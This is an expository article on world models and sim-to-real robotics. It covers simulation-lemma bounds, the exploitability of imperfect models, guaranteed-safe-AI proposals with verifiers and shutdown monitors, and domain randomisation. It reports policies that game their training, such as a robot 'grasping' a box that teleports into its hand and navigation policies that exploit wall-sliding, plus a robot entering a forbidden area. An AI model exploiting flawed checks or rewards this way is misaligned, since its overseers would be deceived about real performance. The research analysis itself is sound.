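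$$\lVert P^\pi_s - \hat P^\pi_s \rVert_1 \le \epsilon_T, \qquad |R^\pi_s - \hat R^\pi_s| \le \epsilon_R.$$

The first expression adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states (the L1 distance). Misplaced probability counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so a model that misplaces 1 per cent has an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.02. If $V^\pi_s$ is the expected discounted reward from $s$, the lemma states that

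$$|V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The limit on the error from merging states that are only nearly alike has the same form. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with a smaller one:

$$|V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

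With a discount of 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100. If the model's rewards are exact ($\epsilon_R = 0$), the two bounds are as follows:

| Probability misplaced at each step | $\epsilon_T$ | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The old bound is nearly as good for very small errors, but at 5 per cent it is useless, because no value can be wrong by more than 100.

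The proof of the tight bound tracks the *overlap* of two distributions, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 minus half the L1 distance, so identical distributions have an overlap of 1 and distributions with no states in common have an overlap of 0. Both processes start in the same state, so their overlap is initially 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the current overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. If each step misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, this lower bound is 0.99 after one step and about 0.37 after a hundred.

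Within the overlap, the real and predicted rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. Outside it they differ by at most 1, the full range. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most

$$1 - (1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t.$$

Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and summing over all steps gives the tight bound. The usual proof of the older lemma in effect adds $\epsilon_T/2$ to the misplaced probability at every step, without limit. At 1 per cent per step, the total reaches 200 per cent after 200 steps, although at most 100 per cent of the probability can be misplaced.

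### Why most errors do less damage

Lobel and Parr construct a case with two states that reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller bound can hold in general. The same thing happens with a robot that earns 1 for every second it stays upright, with a discount of 0.99 per second. If it never falls in the simulator, its value there is 100. If in reality it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each second and can't get up again, its value is only 50.25. The discount has the same effect as a 1 per cent chance that the run ends at each step, so the falls nearly double the chance of ending and nearly halve the value.

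The error in value is this large because every prediction error goes in the same direction, loses the full reward and lasts forever. If the fallen robot had a 10 per cent chance of getting up each second, and the simulator were right about that, the error in value would shrink from 49.75 to about 8.3. Prediction errors that move probability between equally valuable states do no harm, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The bound also uses the largest prediction error in any state, so a model that is badly wrong only in states the robot rarely visits will usually have a much smaller error in value than the bound allows, unless the policy steers the robot towards those states.

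### Why optimising makes it worse

Suppose a planner chooses among a thousand policies, each with a true value of 50, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The estimates are correct on average, but the planner picks the policy with the highest one, which will be about 66. This error grows as the planner searches more policies. The highest estimate would be about 58 with ten policies and about 74 with a million.

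In this example the planner gets a worse result than predicted, but no other policy would have done better. Now add a policy that is worth 60 and that the model estimates correctly. With ten other policies, each worth 50, at least one gets an estimate above 60 about one time in five. With a thousand, this happens almost every time, and the planner chooses a policy worth 50 over the one worth 60.

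A learned model's errors tend to be largest where data are scarce, and an optimiser that never acts in the real world gets no feedback to correct them.

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real world. A planner's loss is the difference in real-world value between the best policy and the one that looks best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the lemma's bound, because the model can understate the best policy's value and overstate the chosen policy's value, each by up to the bound.

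For example, suppose the robot can cross a lobby on carpet or on tiles, and the simulator's chance of falling is wrong by one percentage point for each:

| Surface | Chance of falling per second, simulator | Chance of falling per second, reality | Value in simulator | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 1.0% | 0% | 50.3 | 100 |
| Tiles | 0.9% | 1.9% | 52.9 | 34.7 |

The planner chooses the tiles and loses about 65 out of 100, although neither surface's value alone is wrong by more than 49.75.

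### A formal account of model exploitation

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this kind of reversal into a definition. Write $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $\mathcal T$. Two sets of dynamics $\mathcal T$ and $\mathcal T'$ are *exploitable*, relative to a task and a set of policies $\Pi$, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

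$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

Carpet and tiles are such a pair. The definition depends only on the order of the policies. A simulator that overstates every policy's value by 30 is not exploitable, because the policy it rates highest is still the best. Errors of only 0.1 may still make a simulator exploitable if they change the order.

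The main theorem states that the two sets of dynamics are exploitable unless at least one gives every policy the same value or policies have the same ranking under both. It assumes that $\Pi$ contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment of its action probabilities. It also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that the agent observes the full state, which a robot with a camera doesn't.

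The proof is based on how a policy's value in the model and its value in reality change as the policy changes. If some small adjustment raises the value in the model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it form an exploitable pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in the open set, the two values always rise and fall together, so the model and reality rank the policies the same way.

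A planner cannot avoid the problem by considering only good policies. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and if two such functions rank policies the same way throughout a small region, they rank them the same way everywhere. So if they disagree about two terrible policies, they also rank some nearly optimal policies in opposite orders. The same holds for nearly deterministic policies.

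The title claims more than the theorem proves, because an imperfect model can still rank every policy correctly. The theorem also counts a reversal of a millionth of a point as exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a version with a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which ignores a reversal unless the model and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability the model misplaces in any step, and call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal above the tolerance is possible if the effective horizon is at most

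$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With 1 per cent misplaced and a tolerance of 5, this safe horizon is about 25 steps. Making the model ten times as accurate extends it only to about 74 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

The planner can lose more than the tolerance. In the lobby, the simulator prefers the tiles by only 2.6 points, so a tolerance of 5 would ignore the reversal, even though it loses the planner 65 points in reality. But within the safe horizon, each policy's value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so the planner can lose at most $2\varepsilon$.

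### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. All the training took place inside a world model that predicts camera images from the robot's commands. The model had learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the real robot handling things without a fixed task. A second network supplied the reward by judging whether an image looked like part of a successful demonstration.

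The policy learned to get the box into the hand without grasping it. When it moved the hand into the pose for lifting, the box teleported into the hand. In another simulated run, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. The teleporting probably occurred because a hand in the lifting pose usually held a box in the recordings, so the model could predict them well without having learned that the hand must first close on the handle. The reward network used only images to judge success, so it counted the result as a success.

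Amigo and colleagues then ran the cheating policies on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table, and recorded what happened. They did this seven times, for 4.4 hours in total. After each round they trained the world model further on the original recordings and everything collected since, and gave it a new reward network. In the example runs they show, the box in the repaired model stays where it is until the hand grasps it. The team also had people in headsets explore the model from the inside to look for faults, and collected more data wherever it behaved strangely.

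On the real robot, the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, and ten attempts are too few to show which is better. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded once. It had scored lower inside the model, so its failures may have come from poor training rather than further exploits of the model.

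### Remedies and their costs

Besides improving the model, engineers can use short rollouts, which give errors less time to build up. Lowering the discount factor also shortens the effective horizon. If a model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step, its value estimate can be wrong by at most about 8 per cent of the highest possible value with a discount of 0.9, compared with almost 50 per cent with 0.99. However, a ten-second plan includes no reward for saving a robot's battery for the afternoon. Many planners therefore add a learned estimate of all the reward beyond the horizon. That estimate can also be too high, and the optimiser will exploit the error.

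*Replanning at each step* means the robot plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Every plan starts from the latest observation, so errors in the predicted state don't accumulate from one plan to the next. But replanning doesn't remove an error the model makes every time. A robot that expects the box to jump into its hand could hold the lifting pose and wait, however often it replans. Replanning also doesn't help if the first action does irreversible damage.

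Replanning also takes a lot of computation. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) describe a common planner that tries 512 sequences of three actions and refines them six times, which takes 9,216 evaluations of the world model for each action the robot takes. Their own planner needs only 15 evaluations. It takes five sequences from a trained policy and improves each once, by calculating which small changes would raise its predicted reward. On a test problem, the two planners took almost the same time, about 18 milliseconds per action, probably because a graphics processor can evaluate many sequences in parallel. The smaller search depends on a good starting policy. With a weaker one, it scored 433 on a set of standard control tasks, while the large search scored 657. Longer plans lowered the scores on some tasks, which Spieler and Behnke attribute to errors in the model.

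An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train to make the same prediction. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they don't, so the planner treats disagreement as a warning and subtracts a penalty for it. In *Dream-MPC*, the networks estimate the value of a plan, and the penalty is 0.01 times the average estimate times the standard deviation. Suppose the estimates for one plan average 70 with a standard deviation of 20, and those for a safer plan average 60 with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner applies the penalty once, the riskier plan scores 56 and the safer one 59.4, so the planner chooses the safer plan.

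The penalty can also steer a planner away from actions that work. When Spieler and Behnke removed it, scores fell slightly on three of four tasks, but the success rate for pressing a button rose from 67 to 100 per cent. Adding the penalty to the planner with the large search lowered its scores in all three groups of tasks when its starting policy was weak. With a better starting policy, scores rose slightly in two of the three groups.

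An ensemble also can't reveal an error when all its members make the same mistake, as the six cloud networks in the climate tests did. A model's own estimate of its uncertainty can be just as misleading. Amigo and colleagues compared how much repeated predictions differed from one another with how wrong they were. For a small model of the box task, the ratio of spread to error was 0.275, so the model greatly underestimated its uncertainty. Policies trained in small models like this one failed every time on the real robots, in all three tasks tested.

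More cautious methods assume the worst case instead of applying a penalty. One treats every uncertain transition as if it led to a dead end. Another, the robust Markov decision process, considers a set of possible dynamics and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. The policy may then miss large gains because it guards against dynamics that never occur.

*New data from where the policy goes* repaired the box model, and it is the only one of these remedies that corrects the model itself. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* lists continuous grounding in real experience as a practical requirement for such models. Some learning algorithms reward the agent for entering uncertain states, rather than penalizing it, because it learns most there. But to collect the data, someone has to run a known-faulty policy on real equipment. This takes a few hours with a box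 on a table, although a faulty policy driving a car in traffic could kill someone. Each round also repairs only the faults in the model that the current policy has exposed, and the next policy may expose others.

Engineers can also train one policy in many variants of a simulator (domain randomisation), so that no single variant's errors are worth exploiting.

### Proofs that hold inside a model

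Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. Dalrymple, known as davidad, also wants to build agent boundaries into world models.

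The proof applies to the world model, so it protects people only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This has the same form as the shrinking overlap in the simulation lemma. With an error of 1 per cent per step, a perfect proof covering 100 steps guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To guarantee 99.9 per cent safety over that hour, its model could be wrong at most about once in 36 million steps. The formula covers the worst case, in which any error may break the specification.

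It is also hard to know $\epsilon$, because the limit has to hold in the situations that the verified policy brings about, and tests under other policies may never reach them. The original box model could have passed many tests on ordinary recordings. A proof in that model that the robot would lift the box would have been valid, but it would have given no assurance that the real robot would do so.

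Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to be cautious. It may give a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and the verifier must then check them all. The coarse corridor model put the chance of the path clearing at 0.3, and it failed when the robot's chime raised that chance to 0.46. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 would have included both values. A model that gives such a range doesn't need closure, because the range can allow for the possible effects of the omitted detail.

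In *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defends this approach under the name "sound overapproximation". Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction can be true without being exact, and if it is true, a proof that relies on it is valid.

Keeping the set small enough to be useful is difficult. If a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second, then after five seconds she could be anywhere within 10 metres. A robot that must avoid that whole area will hardly ever move. After half a second she can be at most a metre away, which leaves the robot some room to move. Ammann therefore suggests adjusting how far ahead the verifier checks. She also wants a monitor that compares what happens with what the model allows and shuts the system down or switches to a trusted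 backup when they don't match.

Critics doubt that this would work outside closed and well-understood settings. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original proposal was drafted, calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible". He adds that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them. But a monitor detects a wrong assumption only after something unexpected has happened, which may be too late. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which seems necessary to prove that an AI system won't manipulate people.

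Dalrymple and colleagues had already responded to the general worry that the world is too complex to model, arguing that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every way of causing harm. Their other argument is stronger. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can examine them.

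*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It also says current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the original proposal, would avoid much of the modelling by placing a simple checker between the AI system and the equipment it controls. His example is a DNA synthesis machine that accepts only sequences on an approved list. The proof then has to show that nobody can get an unlisted sequence past the checker. This requires a model of the machine and of possible attacks on it, but not of what DNA does in the human body. A biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences to approve, and the proof doesn't cover its judgement.

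## How do robots trained in simulators fare in the real world?

Robotics allows an unusually direct test of a simulator, because engineers can train a policy in it and then run the same policy on a real machine. They call this *zero-shot transfer* if the policy gets no further training. It works well for drones and walking robots, but less reliably for robots that handle objects.

### What a physics engine leaves out

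A typical physics engine treats a robot as a set of perfectly rigid parts with ideal joints, and its motors deliver the commanded force at once. Aljalbout and colleagues match each simplification with the failure it tends to cause:

| Left out or simplified | Effect on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Parts that bend, joints with play in them | Links vibrate under load, and soft objects behave in ways the policy never met |
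| Contact and friction | Objects slip out of the grip |
| Lag and dead zones in the motors | Movements are jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed |
| Falling battery voltage | The motors produce less torque than the policy expects |
| Communication delays and lost messages | The robot freezes, slows down or moves in jerks |
| Sensor errors that depend on the scene | A policy trained with simple random noise fails when errors come in patterns |
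| Wear and heat | Performance drifts over time |

Contact is especially hard to model. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computation, physics engines usually reduce this to a few contact points and a simple friction rule.

Even short delays between command and response matter. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds in two four-legged robots. At the top speed of one of them, ANYmal, a joint turns nearly 4 degrees in that time.

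In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) moved an object-search system from a simulator to a real Spot robot. Motion blur and distortion from the camera made the system miss objects as large as wheelie bins, so they had to lower the confidence it needed to accept a detection.

### Measuring the real robot

The obvious remedy is to measure the robot and put the values into the simulator, which engineers call *system identification*. Bjelonic and his co-authors do it as follows:

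1. They hang the robot up so that its legs swing freely, command all the joints to swing back and forth at a rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, and record the movements.
2. They replay the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different guesses for the inertia, damping, friction and position error of every joint, and for one overall delay. A robot with 12 joints has 49 such values.
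3. They score each copy by the average squared distance between the real and simulated joint positions,
$$\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert q_i^{\text{real}} - q_i^{\text{sim}}\big\rVert^2,$$
and a search program makes new guesses close to the best ones. This takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.
4. They train a walking policy in the simulator with the fitted values.

The method works only if different parameter values produce different recordings. Doubling a joint's inertia, damping, friction and controller strength together leaves its motion exactly the same. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore treat the controller's settings as known and estimate only a few parameters.

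Measuring each part separately isn't enough either. In one hip joint of the robot Tytan, the fitted inertia was about four times the value expected from the motor alone. The fitted value probably includes other effects that the simulator lacks, so it may not hold for very different movements. However, the simulated leg still matched the real one under different controller settings.

Policies trained this way ran on three main robots and ten others. During training, Bjelonic and colleagues varied the ground friction, the terrain and random pushes, but not the robot's own dynamics. This is sensible because an engineer can measure a robot in the laboratory but can't measure every floor it will walk on.

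### Randomising what nobody can measure

In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new parameter values from chosen ranges for each training run. The policy usually doesn't receive these values as input, so it has to learn behaviour that works across the ranges.

Suppose the hospital robot has to round a bend with a radius of about one metre. At speed $v$, in metres per second, it slides unless the friction coefficient $\mu$ of the floor is at least $v^2/10$. Its reward is its speed if it gets round and zero if it slides. A policy that can't sense the friction has to choose one speed for all floors, and the best choice depends on the training range:

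| Friction in training | Speed learned (m/s) | Lowest friction at which it gets round |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 | 2.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.3 |

If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the first policy slides every time and the second gets round. If the coefficient is exactly 0.6, the second policy is 18 per cent slower than necessary.

The last row shows a less familiar problem. Training maximizes the average reward, and when the range is very wide, the speed with the best average makes the robot slide on the most slippery quarter of the floors. A penalty of 3 or more for sliding would reduce the speed to 1 metre per second, which is safe throughout the range but less than half the speed the floor of 0.6 allows.

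A robot that could sense friction could choose the right speed for each floor. Over friction values from 0.4 to 0.8, it would average 2.44 metres per second instead of 2. Rapid motor adaptation, a method Aljalbout and colleagues describe, aims to do this by training a network to estimate hidden properties such as friction while the robot moves.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured the trade-off on real racing drones. They trained networks for a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone, and varied each measured parameter by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. Each network then flew a figure-eight track of seven gates three times, for 12 seconds each. The reward mostly counts metres of progress towards the next gate. Averaged over the three flights, the rewards were:

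| Randomisation | 3-inch, simulator | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulator | 5-inch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |

The network trained without randomisation scored best in the simulator, but in reality it soon stopped passing through the gates. The network trained with 30 per cent randomisation had the smallest gap between simulated and real performance, but it was slow in both. The 10 per cent network earned the highest real-world reward, though on the 5-inch drone the 20 per cent network passed through slightly more gates. The best amount of randomisation therefore depends on whether one measures reward or gates passed.

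The flights were short, and only one network was tested per setting. External cameras tracked the drone's position, so the experiment tests the dynamics and not the drone's own vision. As the battery drained from full to nearly empty over the three flights, the randomised networks lost hardly any reward.

The range of parameters randomised in training has to include those of the real machine. In the simulator, networks trained for one of two drones almost always crashed on the other, even with 30 per cent randomisation. A general network, trained on ranges wide enough for both, flew both real drones but scored lower than every specialised network except those trained without randomisation. Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the general network its recent states or the true parameters, which should have let it adapt. Neither clearly helped, and they suspect that the network needed longer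 training or different settings.

Randomising one parameter can sometimes replace randomising several. Errors in a drone's mass, its propellers' thrust and its battery voltage all make the actual thrust consistently too high or too low. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) therefore varies the strength of gravity in training, so that the policy learns to correct its thrust from its measured velocity. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) adapts a legged robot's policy in a learned model of the robot's dynamics instead of relying on fixed randomisation ranges.

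### Correcting the simulator or avoiding its weak parts

Measurement and randomisation both depend on some setting of the simulator resembling the real robot. A simulator that treats a flexible arm as rigid has no such setting. In that case, engineers can take the commands sent to the real robot, replay them in the simulator, record where the results differ, and train a network to predict the difference. The simulator then adds the network's correction at every step while the robot trains. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a network that supplies the air forces missing from a model of a fast drone. Such a correction is reliable only for movements similar to those in the recordings.

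For motors, a common version is the *actuator network*, which replaces the simulated motor. It learns from recordings of a real joint how much torque a command will produce. This usually requires torque sensors in the joints, but the method of Bjelonic and colleagues doesn't need them. They report that their ANYmal policy used 32 per cent less energy per unit of weight and distance travelled than earlier methods. But their reward also penalizes energy losses directly, so better motor parameters may explain only part of the reduction.

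If a robot will work in one known place, engineers can rebuild that place in the simulator. They photograph or scan it, reconstruct its geometry, work out which parts move and how, and add realistic textures and lighting. Working out how parts move is now harder than reproducing geometry and appearance. For example, a video of a closed cupboard shows little about how its door opens and nothing about how stiff the hinge is.

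Small flaws in a simulator's geometry can make it worse at predicting how robots perform in the real world. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues scanned several layouts of a test room for a simulator. When they removed 5 per cent of the triangles that made up the scanned surfaces, the correlation between simulated and real results fell by 23 per cent.

It takes less work to keep the policy from relying on whatever the simulator gets wrong. Depth images are easier to simulate than colour images because they don't depend on texture and depend much less on lighting. A policy can also command velocities and leave the motors to the real robot's own controller, as Spot's policy did in the office lobby. These methods coarse-grain the policy's observations and actions. They fail when the task depends on the detail left out, as when a robot has to feel an object slipping.

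### Training on simulated and real data together

For tasks such as picking up a cup, engineers often train a policy to imitate demonstrations. They can mix many simulated demonstrations with a few real ones, which they call *co-training*. *HyperSim* (2026) writes this as a single loss to minimize,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data. With $\alpha = 1$ the policy never sees real data. With 10,000 simulated and 200 real demonstrations and $\alpha = 0.9$, each real demonstration comes up between five and six times as often as each simulated one, so the real data aren't drowned out.

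*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) tested the method on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 45.3 per cent of attempts on average, and those trained on the full mixture in 83.2 per cent. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a door, where success rose from 10 to 100 per cent. On the other five tasks, the average rose from 52 to 80 per cent.

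The order of training also seems to matter. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a robot hand moved an object between its fingers. Co-training on simulated and real data together reached 93.3 per cent success, compared with 73.3 per cent for real data alone and 76.7 per cent for simulated data first and real data afterwards. These figures are for one object, and results without co-training varied widely. Adding real demonstrations beyond 200 brought no further gain.

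*Zero-HLM* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a humanoid that walks and handles objects. With 100 real demonstrations per task, raising the number of simulated ones from 400 to 800 increased average success from 46.7 to 53.3 per cent, a difference of four trials in sixty. On the one task where the paper also tested 800 simulated demonstrations alone, the robot did better with those than with either mixture. The paper suggests that simulated and real images still looked too different for the policy to learn well from both.

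The two results are compatible. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* tests whether simulated data help a policy that already has real data, while *Zero-HLM* tests whether real data help one that already has good simulated data.

### Why flying and walking transfer better than handling

An autonomous drone first beat champion pilots in head-to-head races in 2022, according to *MonoRace* (2026), which presents a winning single-camera racing system. In April 2025, a competition in Abu Dhabi with a $1 million prize fund matched the best autonomous drones against the best human pilots in knockout races. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy flew its best lap in 5.10 seconds, compared with 5.19 for a champion-level pilot. The policy was not trained on the real drone, although its simulator used real flight data.

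The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena fitted with instruments, but without the instruments it was only competitive with a champion.

Success rates for flying, walking and handling aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ. But there is a physical reason to expect handling to transfer worse. If a hovering drone's motors give 10 per cent less thrust than its simulator predicted, the drone accelerates downwards at about 1 metre per second squared and is 5 millimetres too low after a tenth of a second. By then, a network like the one in the racing experiment, which updates 1,000 times a second, has had a hundred chances to correct the error.

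Suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram box between two fingers. Each finger must press with at least 4.1 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.6, or 4.9 newtons if it is 0.5. A policy that learned to press with 4.5 newtons will always hold the box in a simulator that sets the coefficient to 0.6, but will always drop it if the real coefficient is 0.5. A modest error in one parameter can therefore turn success into failure, and the robot may not be able to try again.

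Walking also depends on contact, but small errors matter less. A four-legged robot touches the ground at a few rubber feet, and it can correct a slightly bad step with the next one. A hand touches objects of many shapes at many points, often where its own fingers block the camera. Slower movements leave more time for corrections, but they don't reveal how slippery an object is.

### Does the simulator pick the right policy?

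Engineers also use simulators to decide which of several policies to put on a robot, and for this they only need the simulator to rank the policies correctly. Kadian and colleagues proposed measuring this by the correlation between the policies' scores in simulation and in reality. A value near 1 means progress in the simulator predicts progress on the robot, and a value near 0 means it doesn't.

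Researchers tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in three layouts of one room, and ran the same 405 trials in a simulator using a scan of the room. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, nearly all the policies reached the goal almost every time in simulation. Their success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18.

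The main cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. Policies learned to use the sliding as a shortcut, a case of model exploitation. The simulator measured the resulting path as a straight line, even where that line ran through the wall.

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of sliding (on or off) and random errors in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random errors, the correlation rose to 0.844. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because they chose the settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Training with sliding hadn't ruined the policies. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards short successful paths, the three trained with it scored between 0.58 and 0.64 in reality, and the six trained without it scored between 0.33 and 0.74. The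 groups differed in other ways too, but sliding had clearly damaged the simulator's predictions more than the policies themselves.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found the same problem in tasks where robots handle objects. On four tasks, scores on a standard simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robot. In simulations built to match the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

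The success of the simulator without leg physics showed that a simulator can match the real set-up without modelling everything. In the same experiments, Truong and colleagues moved policies between two simulators. One policy trained with full physics reached the goal in 49.8 per cent of tests in its own simulator but 22.3 per cent in the other, although both used the same physics engine. Testing a policy in a second simulator can show, before anyone risks a robot, that it has learned the quirks of the first.

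The researchers then made the simple simulator more realistic by adding speed errors during training, based on 6,000 samples of how far the real Spot's speed differed from the commanded speed. The robot already reached every goal, but its path efficiency score rose from about 83 to 88 or 89 per cent. Realism helped when it concerned the variables the policy used.

In recent trials by Chua and colleagues, a Spot robot found the right object in 30 of 66 searches on a university floor, a success rate of 0.455, compared with 0.539 in simulation. An operator had to stop it from walking into glass twice, and it entered a forbidden area five times. Its camera measured depth only up to 3 metres, compared with 5 in simulation. But the real test also included small objects, such as a whiteboard marker, that the simulated test didn't. Without them the real success rate is 0.52, so the harder targets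 may account for most of the difference.

### People and cars that follow a script

Aljalbout and colleagues report that robot simulators usually give simulated people preset movements and a few basic reactions. A policy trained in such a simulator can rely on behaviour that real people don't show. For example, if simulated people never stop walking, a hospital robot can learn to pass close behind them, and it may hit a real person who stops to read a message.

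Driving simulators have the same problem when other cars replay recorded paths. Suppose a recorded driver was travelling at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the tested program takes that driver's place but drives at 12 metres per second, the replayed car runs into it after about seven seconds, where a real driver would have braked. An oncoming car may also brake for the program's car while it is still waiting at a junction, because the recorded driver had already pulled out.

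nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from real recordings, lets researchers compare both kinds of traffic. As *Plan-R1* (2025) explains, each test lasts 15 seconds, and the other cars either replay their recorded paths or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's speed from the traffic ahead. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety and comfort. The results below come from *Plan-R1*, *MDG* (2025) and *CaRL* (2025):

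| What drives the tested car | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| Diffusion Planner, which imitates human driving | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL, trained by trial and error | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| IDM itself | 75.6 | 77.3 |

The recorded human path scores 13 points lower in reactive traffic than in replayed traffic because it can't adjust when other cars move differently, for example by braking for a car that now arrives earlier. Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitation, also loses points, which *CaRL* attributes to the difficulty of adapting from the replayed traffic it saw in training. Diffusion Planner is less than two points behind CaRL in replayed traffic and nearly eight points behind in reactive traffic.

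Reactive traffic can also favour the wrong planner. PDM-Closed uses IDM in its planning, so in this test it shares a model with the cars around it. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars that had learned to react, and found that the advantage of rule-based planners did not carry over. Learned traffic is also limited, because it learns from recordings of people reacting to human drivers, and people may react differently to a robot car.

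## Do world models learned from data close the gap?

A hand-written simulator leaves out whatever its builder couldn't write down, such as how a towel folds or how a cable drags on a robot's arm. Recordings of a real robot capture the visible effects of these details. A *video world model* learns from many recordings to predict the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's commands. It doesn't need equations for cloth or a scan of the room. Engineers can run a policy in it by feeding the policy predicted images instead of real ones.

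### How a video model becomes a simulator

Video contains too many pixels to predict one by one, so one network first compresses it into a smaller set of numbers, and the world model works on those. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, describe a common way to train such a model. They take the compressed video $x_0$ of a recorded movement and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

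$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

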